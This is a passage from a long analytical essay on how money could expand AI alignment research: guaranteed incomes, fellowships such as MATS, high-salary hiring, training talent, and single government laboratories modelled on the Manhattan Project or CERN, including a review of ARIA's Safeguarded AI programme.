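The calculation depends on universities, though, which pay most faculty salaries and have already decided, through hiring, who counts as a researcher. Vaesen and Katzav answer the worry about accountability by noting that the money would go only to university employees whose published work other scholars check. Independent alignment researchers aren't employed by a university. If AISI had divided its £27 million equally among the 800 or so applicants to the Alignment Project, each would have received about £34,000,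 less than one year of the proposed income, with nothing left for equipment.

### Paying people not to build more capable AI

Some people who train for alignment work end up making AI more capable, because they can't find a safety job or because safety jobs pay too little. One LessWrong reader therefore suggested that alignment organisations hire far more people than they need, to keep them out of capabilities research. Another objected that this would reward people for threatening to work on capabilities. Once people learned that the field pays those who might otherwise do capabilities work, some would prepare for that work to get the offer. This reader expected this to happen in practice, based on conversations with people in the field.

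The first reader replied that organisations could pay slightly less than each person's market value, and wondered how many people had both the skills and the desire to game such a system. Lower pay would certainly discourage people with good jobs. But if offers are linked to market value, the people AI companies want most still get paid more, so learning capabilities skills remains a good way to raise one's income.

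A basic income largely avoids this problem, because everyone receives the same $60,000 whether or not they could work for an AI company. But because the payment is the same for everyone, it would rarely keep anyone from joining one. A programmer with an offer of $600,000 would give up $540,000 by taking the basic income instead. It would keep out people who prefer alignment work and need only enough to live on, but that may not slow AI development much, since a company that loses one applicant can usually hire another.

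### Smaller promises

A funder could give researchers much of this security without paying everyone forever. The costs below assume the $60,000 income, except for shared computing, which assumes $24,000 a year per user.

| Version | Terms | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge loans | Three months' pay for up to 200 people whose promised grants are late | $3 million, most of it repaid |
| Five-year fellowships | 100 people, with a review at the end | $30 million |
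| Shared computing and data | 1,000 users, with a fixed allowance each | $24 million a year |
| Lifelong income | 20 people | $30 million, which stays invested |

Bridge loans would most directly address researchers' complaints after FTX's collapse. The lender wouldn't have to judge the research, because another funder would already have approved it. The lender would lose money only when a promised grant never arrived, as happened to many of the Future Fund's grantees. But the researcher would still have to apply again the following year.

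Some arrangements need no foundation. *What are some low-cost outside-the-box ways to do/fund alignment research?* suggests alternating a year of paid IT work with a year of research, or living in a cheap shared house where one salaried person supports the others. A housemate can see who is really working, which a distant grantmaker cannot. However, researchers who alternate years do half as much research, and those who depend on a housemate lose their income if the two fall out.

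Five-year fellowships have the best evidence behind them, because they resemble HHMI's programme. When HHMI ends an appointment, it also keeps paying for two years so that scientists can look for other money without closing their laboratories. If an alignment funder did the same and declined to renew 15.5% of its fellows, it would add less than $2 million to the $30 million in the table. But HHMI needs excellent judges, and it chooses scientists who already have an independent record. Azoulay and colleagues warned that the programme's feedback might get worse if it grew drastically. Alignment has few senior people who could judge applicants, and most beginners have no record to judge.

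Shared resources would address the objection about equipment. In 2026 a writer on the EA Forum proposed buying computing power, datasets and specialised models and letting AI safety researchers use them without having their proposals reviewed. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, was by then opening centres in San Francisco and Berlin that offer grants, offices and local computing. A commenter on the proposal predicted that almost all of the resources would go to projects the funder disliked, and pointed out that a basic income at least limits what each person gets. The writer accepted that shared resources would need limits on how much each person could use and for what, but did not want anyone to judge whose research was best.

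A commons of computing time would attract start-ups and capabilities researchers rather than people who only want free money, since nobody can live on computing time. Start-ups and capabilities researchers may be harder to detect, because their experiments can look much like safety research. A limit of one chip per person would keep out anyone who wanted to train a large model, including safety researchers who needed to.

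The case for paying researchers for life depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. If it comes within ten years, most of the $1.5 million set aside for each researcher would pay for work after the critical period. A ten-year promise would cost about $490,000 per person if the money earned 4% a year, so the same endowment could support three times as many people. But if advanced AI took thirty years, the researchers would have to look for a new income after a decade away from ordinary careers.

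## Can money find or train more able researchers?

A guaranteed income would mostly go to people who already want to do alignment research. To bring in more able people, a funder could hire established experts within months, train adults within a year or so, or start with children and wait decades. Hiring is the fastest option and by far the most expensive per person.

### Hiring at Meta's prices

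In GradientDissenter's most optimistic case, 50 exceptional people at $100 million each would cost $5 billion a year, and 200 more junior people at $10 million each would add $2 billion. The $7 billion total is about 32 times the rough estimate of what the whole AI safety field spends.

The $100 million figure comes from Meta's 2025 recruiting drive, but nobody outside the company knows exactly what it offered. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* traces the number to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of that size. Meta's Andrew Bosworth told employees that the $100 million offered to some people was total compensation, not a bonus. Wired reported that the sum covered only the first year of larger deals.

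A reported deal gives a better idea of the yearly price. *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (Axios, 2025) reports that Meta was to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first. At that average of $62.5 million a year, the 50 stars would cost $3.1 billion a year and the whole scheme $5.1 billion. However, Meta pays largely in its own stock, which a charity does not have. A charity could pay in donated shares of AI companies, but then its safety researchers would profit when the companies whose models they study succeed.

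GradientDissenter doubted that the scheme would work even with the money, because many employees are loyal to their companies and the best are already rich. People who have not chosen safety work may enjoy it less than making models more capable, and may also be worse at it. The number of people able to manage the junior hires would limit how many the scheme could take on.

Meta's experience supports the point about loyalty. It reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, though a spokesman called the report "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch and his colleagues turned Meta down, and TechSpot's *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers* reported that some of them cited loyalty to their mission. But Tulloch joined Meta in late 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and within a year he was leaving. *AI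 researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse models.

Several of Meta's other prized recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI. Top researchers care about computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to follow their own approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A charity could offer that freedom but could not match a leading AI company's computing power.

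Still, Meta may have got what it needed from Tulloch, since he stayed until the product was ready. Alignment research may need longer commitments. The biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, for example, took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers.

In June 2026 Meta also hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that looks for weaknesses in AI systems and builds safeguards against them. Meta and the team parted ways about four months later. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", and People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* attributes the split to different ways of working. Neither side has published the terms, so the case offers little evidence about pay. Funders who plan to buy whole teams and put them into a new organisation could face the same problem.

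### Ordinary salaries and famous mathematicians

A 2026 proposal on the EA Forum would hire senior researchers at AI companies rather than the few people who command $250 million deals. It would pay each researcher $500,000 to $1 million a year, which it estimates most of them already earn. Salaries for 250 people would cost $125 million to $250 million a year, at most 4% of GradientDissenter's total. An offer that only matches current pay would also attract people who already want to change jobs, which partly answers the worry about motivation.

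In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities chose a similar idea as one of its five most promising projects for reducing existential risk. The organisation knew of no programme that helped people with experience of frontier models move into safety, and suggested offering them high salaries and projects they could join immediately. Its researchers had spent at most about an hour on each idea, and expected to drop about 40% of the ideas after a closer look.

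Kross was thinking of more ambitious hires when he mentioned von Neumann. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that a funder could not pay geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work, because they would not know where the real difficulties were and the funder could not tell good work from bad. Mathematicians also prove their ability on problems whose answers others can check, and alignment has few such problems.

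Scott Aaronson's experience gives this argument some support. Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing, took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 and worked on AI safety at OpenAI for two years. His best-known result there was a way to watermark text by subtly steering a model's choice of words, so that anyone with the key can detect the watermark. This could help catch cheating and propaganda, but it does not help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. One researcher is too few to settle the question, and even a brilliant one may need more than two years in a new field.

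The UK Alignment Project took a cheaper approach. It attracted well-known economists and physicists with grants that averaged at most £450,000 and let them keep their university posts. If their projects go well, a funder could support many more such scholars for what Meta pays one star researcher.

Exceptional people can also stop working on the problem they came to solve. In July 2023, one reader of Kross's list named Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as a living equivalent of von Neumann who was about to focus on alignment. Sutskever left OpenAI ten months later and started his own company.

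### Does extra money just raise pay?

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the University of Chicago economist Austan Goolsbee used American wage data and found that part of any increase in government research spending raises researchers' pay without producing more research. Most research money goes on salaries, and a country cannot quickly produce more scientists, so employers compete for much the same people. The effect was strongest in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves could be 30% to 50% too high.

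The number of researchers that extra money adds depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. If all the money goes on salaries and the elasticity is *e*, doubling the budget multiplies pay by 2^(1/(1+*e*)) and the number of researchers by 2^(*e*/(1+*e*)).

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay when the budget doubles | Rise in the number of researchers |
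|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% |
| 3 | 19% | 68% |
| 10 | 7% | 88% |

Alignment as a whole probably belongs near the bottom of this table, because it can recruit from the much larger field of machine learning. Doubling the number of technical researchers in AI safety would require hiring only 0.6% of the 100,000 people in Aschenbrenner's estimate, too few to change what programmers and engineers earn.

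The top rows are more realistic for the few people who can lead an alignment research programme. A funder who offers them more money will mostly raise their pay or move them between organisations. The market for the best machine learning researchers is tight too, and Meta's offers pushed up salaries across the industry.

Goolsbee also warned that government spending makes scientists more expensive for employers who receive none of it. In alignment, those employers would often be other nonprofits. Suppose a new institute hires 50 people at $1 million each, and other organisations have to raise the pay of 300 staff by $100,000 each to keep them. The institute's $50 million of hiring then costs those organisations $30 million a year, which a donor would not see in the institute's accounts.

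### Training adults

Training eases this problem by adding people who can do the work. The largest AI safety research fellowship, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor for about three months. MATS (2026) reported that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and that it made roughly 120 offers. It also reported that fellows received $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel.

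Ryan Kidd, who answered donors' questions for MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. MATS moved from two programmes a year to three in 2026. If each took 120 people, the yearly cost at that price would be about $15 million. One of GradientDissenter's $100 million salaries would pay for about 2,450 fellowships.

MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. It reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have helped found organisations or research teams. If none of the alumni now working in the field would have entered it otherwise, each new safety worker cost about $51,000. But people who compete for one of 120 places are already keen, and many would have entered anyway. If only a quarter of those who entered did so because of MATS, the cost per additional worker rises to $204,000. That is about the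 cost of employing one researcher for a year, so it is still cheap if the person stays for ten years.

A few MATS alumni have gone on to make AI more capable. In a 2024 survey, MATS listed two who worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, though one of them also worked on alignment. A training programme can't control where its graduates work, and safety research takes much the same skills as making AI more capable.

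It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, 32 said the programme had helped by improving their skills, 30 by strengthening their résumés, 24 by giving them professional connections and 21 through a mentor's reference. Only 123 people responded, and satisfied alumni were probably more likely to respond. The benefits other than skills mainly help employers notice someone. That is valuable if good candidates would otherwise go unnoticed, but if the number of jobs is fixed, a stronger résumé mostly helps one applicant beat another.

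MATS could learn more about its programme's effect by comparing the later careers of applicants it barely accepted and applicants it barely rejected, since the two groups should be similar. The comparison could include the roughly 63 people it put on a waiting list in summer 2026.

### Can anyone spot talent in advance?

MATS has looked for a trait that predicts research success as height does in Kross's basketball comparison, but has not found one. In three cohorts, application materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A timed coding test predicted who was admitted, but not how well they did in the program.

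These results probably make selection look worse than it is, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. Anyone admitted with a poor coding score must have had some other strength, so the test could be useful for sorting applicants and still appear useless among fellows. But the results do show how hard it is to rank the strongest candidates, which makes paying one person $100 million a year much riskier. A funder could instead spread the money over many fellowships and decide whom to keep supporting after seeing their work.

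Mentors' average ratings also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, whether individual mentors or a partly centralized process chose the fellows. MATS concluded that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does. But mentors may rate each cohort against what they have come to expect, in which case the averages would not show a real change in quality.

Fellowship programmes would run out of mentors before they ran out of money. The summer programme used about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows. At that ratio, 2,450 fellows a year, split into three successive groups, would need about 680 mentors at a time, more than the total number of full-time technical AI safety researchers.

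### Can people learn security mindset?

A training programme would be worth more if it could teach abilities that people usually regard as innate. The security expert Bruce Schneier illustrated one such ability in *The Security Mindset* (2008). A company sold ant farms without ants, and customers sent in a card to have ants posted to them. Schneier noticed that anyone could have live ants sent to someone else, whereas most people would think about how odd it is to post ants. He believed that this way of thinking was hard to teach, though he praised a University of Washington class that was trying.

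Yudkowsky drew a further distinction in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). An ordinary paranoid imagines attacks and blocks each one. Someone with deep security mindset tries to design a system whose safety depends on few assumptions, so that attacks nobody has thought of also fail. Alignment researchers need the second ability more, because they can't list in advance everything a system smarter than them might try.

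Computer science teachers have found practical exercises for teaching the security mindset. In *Teaching the Security Mindset with Reference Monitors* (2014), Justin Cappos and Richard Weiss described a course in which students write a small program that enforces a security rule and then try to break their classmates' versions. Students soon see whether an attack works. Nobody can test a plan for controlling a future AI system that quickly, so success in the course may not carry over to alignment.

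Other research suggests that habits of thought can carry over from one subject to another. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), tested American graduate students on everyday problems involving statistics and research methods. Psychology students improved by roughly 70% over two years, while chemistry students hardly improved. The psychology students had spent those years dealing with uncertain evidence about people. So security mindset might also grow slowly through regular practice, and a weekend workshop might do little.

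The lottery trial suggested earlier, with 100 people on a course and 100 without one, could test this. Six months later, both groups would look for hidden flaws in proposed alignment methods. A trial of that size would reliably detect only a fairly large effect, about 0.4 standard deviations or more. A smaller benefit could still justify a cheap course, but the funder would need several hundred more people to confirm it.

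### Starting with children

A child who enters an alignment school at six in 2027 would finish a doctorate in about 2048, and a child born from an embryo chosen that year would finish in the 2050s. If a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment will still be an open problem in 2048, the school loses 70% of its expected value even if it can produce good researchers. Kross's global halt would raise that chance, but a donor who can't bring about a halt should not plan on one.

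The case for early training rests on famous successes. Stephen McAleese pointed to Soviet chess, China's sports schools and the school where Lee Sedol learned the board game Go. He also noted that Mozart, von Neumann, the philosopher John Stuart Mill and the chess player Judit Polgár grew up in ordinary families with ambitious parents and extra tutoring. Early training suits chess and Go because players learn within hours whether a strategy worked. These examples don't show how often such training succeeds, because there is no record of the children who had the same tutoring and never became famous.

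Large studies are less encouraging. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2014), followed 1,650 Americans who had scored in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning at about 13. Around the age of 50, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. That is far above the rate for the general population, but if a school enrolled 1,000 such children, about 40 might become research professors across all subjects, and only some of them would choose alignment.

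Embryo selection would add very few able researchers. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that parents who chose the embryo with the best genetic score would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average. In a normal distribution, that raises the share of people above 145 from 0.13% to 0.23%, so a programme would need about 10,000 births to get ten more people above that level. At an assumed $20,000 per birth for fertility treatment, each additional person would cost $20 million and might not choose to work on alignment. Better genetic scores would increase the gain, but the children would still need to grow up. Editing an embryo's genes might do more, but it is illegal in many countries, and a mistake would harm the child for life.

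The ethical objections apply even if the methods work. A child cannot agree to a career that adults chose before her birth, and she may feel that her parents' love depends on her pursuing it. John Stuart Mill's father began teaching him Greek at three, and at 20 Mill fell into a depression that he later blamed partly on this education.

A former participant in the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for gifted teenagers, replied to Kross's list by attacking the idea of training children to solve adults' problems, and later apologised for the tone. The writer felt that many effective altruists had seen them as a possible Ender Wiggin, the boy in the novel *Ender's Game* whom adults train to win a war. The writer had come to see themselves that way too, with a deep sense that "no one will save you or those you love", and was now slightly burnt out. They thought many other people, including adults,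 would cope less well with that responsibility.

The writer mostly blamed their own personality and what they had read about personal responsibility and near-certain doom, rather than the programme, though seeing themselves as one of the best people the programme could find had made the feeling worse. Kross replied that he had never proposed military training for children. But a school that picks exceptional pupils and tells them that humanity may die out without their help would create the same pressure, however kind its teachers were. A short voluntary course for 17-year-olds, with no expectation that they would go into alignment, would put less pressure on them. They would also be only a few years from applying to MATS.

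## Should a government run the work as one laboratory?

A government could hire able researchers itself and put them all to work on alignment in one laboratory. People who propose this usually model it on the Manhattan Project or CERN. In the Manhattan Project, the US Army built the first atomic bombs in secret. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states and publishes its results. Stephen McAleese preferred CERN because it is more recent and has no military purpose.

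### The Manhattan Project

The Army took over the American bomb programme in the summer of 1942 and tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945. General Leslie Groves ran the programme and answered to a small committee of senior officials and the Secretary of War. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, worked under Groves. The programme employed about 130,000 people at its peak and had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's money.

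Little of this money paid for research. More than 80% of it went to the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which made the uranium and plutonium, while about 4% went to Los Alamos. Alignment has no equivalent of these plants, because nobody knows what such plants would produce.

Groves also had a physical theory to work from. Physicists had discovered and explained nuclear fission by early 1939, and Enrico Fermi's team achieved a controlled chain reaction in December 1942. From the theory, Groves knew what material he needed and roughly how much. He did not know the best way to make it, so he paid for several methods at once. When Los Alamos learned in 1944 that its design for a plutonium bomb would fail, it quickly moved most of its staff to another design. Managers could make such choices because they could weigh what a plant produced and, in the end, see whether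 a bomb exploded.

The director of an alignment laboratory would have neither advantage. Researchers disagree about what would make a very capable system safe, and a system that passes every test today may still behave badly once it is more capable. A director could fund several approaches at once, as Groves did, but would have no common measure for deciding which to drop.

### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, and it had 25 members in 2025. The members together pay about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, roughly in proportion to their national incomes, and each has one vote on CERN's council. The founders chose Switzerland to keep the laboratory neutral and open to scientists from many countries, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. CERN's founding treaty bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public.

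CERN centralises the machine but not the research. No university could afford the Large Hadron Collider, which fills a 27-kilometre tunnel. CERN's staff of about 2,500 mostly build and run the equipment, while more than 10,000 visiting scientists, most of them employed by universities and institutes elsewhere, carry out the experiments. Two rival teams built separate detectors on the same ring, and both found the Higgs boson in 2012, so each could confirm the other's result.

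Alignment's closest equivalent to a collider is a large computing cluster with access to the most capable models. Unlike a collider, a cluster is still useful if only half of it is built, since it can run about half as many experiments, and researchers can use it from anywhere. Training one of the largest models is more like building a collider because it takes thousands of chips working together. But most alignment researchers don't need to train their own if a company will let them study and modify a model it has already trained.

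### Which laboratories would work on safety?

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) outlined a laboratory dedicated to safety research, called an AI Safety Project. It would give leading researchers from many countries plenty of computing power and access to companies' models. The outline included no budget or sponsoring government. Ho and colleagues warned that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models, and that companies might refuse access for security reasons.

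The most detailed European plan is *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The centre wants the laboratory to make trustworthy AI its core mission and pursue several lines of research at once, but it also wants Europe to compete in large general-purpose models. These aims can conflict if the laboratory finds a worrying flaw in its best model, because stopping to study the flaw could delay its efforts to catch up with American companies.

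Other projects with a similar label have little to do with safety. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she wanted to repeat CERN's success, but a spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference was symbolic. The Commission's main project so far is RAISE, a "virtual institute" that EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) described as a way to help researchers build AI tools for science. Hoos and Irgens complained in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of a real CERN for AI.

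On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched something closer to a single government laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reported that their European Future AI Initiative will set up a nonprofit laboratory owned by a consortium of states. It will study models of the physical world, new training methods and simulation. Alignment is not on its published list of topics. A group of private partners, led by the American chip company AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, has promised €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help.

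| Project | Main purpose | Money | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI | Trustworthy AI and competitive European models | €35 billion over three years | Proposal |
| European Future AI Initiative | New kinds of AI model | Over €1 billion, partly in kind | Launched; work to start in 2027 |
| RAISE | AI tools for scientists | €100 million | Pilot; expansion depends on the next EU budget |
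| Genesis Mission (United States) | AI tools for scientists | Over $5 billion | 278 projects chosen in July |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing models and supporting safety research | Extra £120 million | Operating |
| Safeguarded AI (United Kingdom) | Mathematical proofs of safety | £59 million | Due to end in late 2027 |

The American government has likened its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but has not organised it that way. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). In November 2024, a congressional advisory commission had recommended something much closer to the original, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. That program would aim to build advanced AI first, so a donor who cares about alignment should not count it as a safety laboratory.

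The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the body in the table closest to a state safety laboratory. Its extra £120 million is part of a package of about £600 million that the British government announced in October 2026, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. More of the package goes to a new biosecurity initiative than to AISI.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

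Britain has also tried a programme built around one technical idea. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, published its plan for Safeguarded AI in 2024. ARIA wanted to offer numerical safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

Researchers would first write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as a power grid, and a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable. A "gatekeeper" AI would then prove that another system's actions keep the chance of those outcomes below a set limit. The approach is attractive because a small, simple program can check a proof found by a far more capable system, so nobody has to trust that system. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is and how completely the statement covers unacceptable outcomes. Nobody can yet write down everything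 people would not want an AI system to do, though engineers can describe a specific failure such as a blackout fairly precisely.

ARIA divided the work among many teams. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, mostly at universities, that together would define one mathematical language. Another nine teams worked on applications, including one that hoped to coordinate electric cars and home batteries on the British grid, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The one large award was £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning.

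ARIA never made that award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities the nonprofit was meant to develop, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. It had already offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared proposals.

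ARIA then cancelled a second round of work on applications such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity, where proofs can show that software is free of certain flaws. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, gave a further reason in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026: the original plan was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, and timely international agreement had become less likely.

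The programme has about a year left, and its results so far are modest. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* highlights a team that interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business, built mathematical models of supply chains and found promising uses for AI in them. This is useful preparation, but not a working system with a safety guarantee.

The programme has also moved away from alignment. Verified software can protect a water company from hackers, including AI systems, without making any AI system more trustworthy. One of the open questions Ammann lists is how much AI agents can help the programme, since that depends on how well aligned they are.

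ARIA could change course easily because it had not yet hired anyone for the part it cancelled. A state laboratory with 2,000 staff, its own buildings and a director who had built a career on gatekeepers would have found it much harder to admit that the plan was out of date.

### Money, models and legal powers

The first argument for a single laboratory is the amount of money required. The Centre for Future Generations' plan would cost nearly €12 billion a year, about nine times CERN's budget and more than 50 times the rough estimate of what the AI safety field now spends. CNA reported that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025. A laboratory that has to train its own leading models therefore needs funding from one or more states. A laboratory that studies other people's models could do a great deal of research with a tenth of that money.

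The better argument for a single government laboratory may be access to companies' unreleased models, though governments have already begun to get that access. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test their models before release, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions of their models with some safeguards removed.

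A government does not have to run a research laboratory to see unreleased models. But testing a finished model for dangerous abilities is much narrower than alignment research, which may require changing how the model learns and training it again. Companies can also withdraw from an agreement. A state could pass a law that compelled them to admit researchers and protected their trade secrets. The law could also cover approved scientists at universities, so researchers would not all have to work for the state to get access.

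### Secrecy and rivalry

A laboratory with access to companies' secrets would have to keep much of its own work secret, and secrecy can make dangerous work more dangerous. During the Second World War, the physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and found workers storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The Army had not told them what the material was for, so they did not know the risk. Los Alamos had to send Richard Feynman to explain the danger.

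Alignment has a similar problem, because a safety method is most valuable if every developer knows about it. CERN can publish everything because the Higgs boson has no military use. A rival might learn how to build an unreleased model by reading about experiments on it, so an alignment laboratory could not publish everything. It could publish its methods and negative results and withhold details of particular models, but its security officers would often prefer to withhold more.

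Secrecy also makes rivals suspicious. Because safety research can resemble work on more capable AI, foreign governments could not easily tell a secret safety laboratory from a secret weapons project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke China to sabotage it or start its own. They were writing about a project to build superintelligence, but their argument would apply to any laboratory that rivals mistook for one. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more broadly that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

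Making the laboratory international would help if the main rivals joined, and a treaty could let them inspect it. A European laboratory without the United States or China would reassure neither country. The politics of the new European projects also favour competition. Emmanuel Macron said of AI that "we want to win this race" when he closed the Paris conference where the seven countries launched their initiative (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026).

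### Who would control it?

Scientists who work for a state do not decide what it does with their results. Many joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. Joseph Rotblat left after learning in late 1944 that Germany was not close to building one, but almost everyone else stayed. In June 1945 a group of the project's scientists in Chicago urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, but the government did not do so. Researchers at a state alignment laboratory could likewise find that their method for making AI systems obedient was most useful to people who wanted to control everyone else.

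Elections can also change what a laboratory is for. Under President Biden, the US AI Safety Institute concentrated on tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and emphasised national security. Congress can also cancel a project outright, as it did in 1993 with the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. CERN is better protected because no single government can cancel its projects, although sharing control makes negotiations slow.

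A government agency that must show a national return may also pass over good alignment projects. Amin and Wichers reported in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA had given over £50 million to American technology companies and venture capital projects. The chair of a parliamentary committee questioned how this benefited Britain, as the law requires. ARIA replied that more than 80% of its funding goes to British teams and that its contracts bring the benefits back to Britain. Public agencies should have to answer such questions, but a good alignment method would benefit every country, and the best person to develop it may live abroad.

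### Does public money make research worse?

John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who reported the shortage of grant money in 2023, would still rather have no funding than public funding. He thinks most politicians know almost nothing about alignment, so they will either choose projects for political reasons or defer to whoever seems expert. He also thinks a sudden, very large increase in funding would attract people whose work has little to do with the real problem. If governments spent $100 billion a year, he expected such work to make up more than 90% of the field.

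He thought the harm would go beyond waste. Typical researchers set a field's standards because they train newcomers, review papers and advise governments. Once most of them do weak work, good researchers struggle to find each other, and newcomers learn the wrong methods.

Wentworth compared this to the American "war on cancer". Cancer drugs fail in clinical trials more often than most other drugs, and he suspected that much of the extra money had paid for poor research. The comparison is not very strong, since cancer may simply be harder to treat than other diseases. He also conceded that cancer research has made steady progress, because trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment has no such test, so he expected public money to do worse there. He guessed that it would achieve less than a tenth of what one would expect from the amount spent, and would probably do net harm, counting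 the research that made AI more capable.

Other LessWrong users thought he was blaming governments for a problem that any large funder would have. Universities support much specialised research that politicians don't understand, and private grantmakers in AI safety often judge applications by superficial signs too. Machine learning is a huge field with a lot of public funding, yet it makes progress, perhaps because its leading conferences reject about three-quarters of papers. French mathematicians, many of whom have permanent public posts, had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, compared with 15 for the United States.

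However, mathematicians can check each other's proofs, while an alignment paper may contain a correct proof about the wrong question. Machine learning researchers can quickly see whether a new method raises a score. Some alignment work offers similar feedback, but Wentworth replied that the worst dangers are those nobody can foresee. A field that rewards measurable progress would neglect them.

Two British programmes suggest that a public funder can be selective. AISI turned down most applicants to its Alignment Project, and ARIA cancelled its largest award when it no longer believed in the plan. It is too early to tell whether AISI chose well. Both programmes are small, and an agency with billions to spend before the end of a financial year would find it harder to turn applicants down. Wentworth's warning is therefore most convincing for a very large budget that arrives all at once.

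Public funders can also distort research by being too impatient. Huxiu reported that the Genesis Mission drops projects after short trial periods, as a venture capitalist might, and that some scientists fear this will hurt long-term basic research. A theorist who needs five years to get results would do badly under this scheme, even with good judges.

### Grants to many small groups

An alternative is to leave researchers where they are and give them grants. The UK Alignment Project does this, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the project also offers computing power and advice from AISI's scientists. Small groups can pursue ideas that a laboratory director would reject, and one bad appointment cannot mislead the whole field. Even for nuclear weapons, the American government decided one laboratory was not enough, and in 1952 it opened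 a second at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos.

McAleese pointed to universities, open-source programmers and online forums as decentralised communities that work well. Someone replied that universities and alignment forums are badly organised for making progress, and that most progress happens in laboratories where people work as a group. This is fair for experiments on large models, which need engineers a professor cannot afford to hire and equipment nobody can build alone, but it is less convincing for theory. ARIA's 22 projects show one way to give scattered theorists a common goal, although it is not yet clear whether they will produce a language that others use.

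A government could also fund several medium-sized institutes. In November 2026, 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists called for independent, science-led AI institutes funded jointly by the EU and its member states, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). Their main concern was competitiveness, but the same arrangement would suit alignment. Three or four institutes could each employ the engineers that a university group lacks while following different research programmes.

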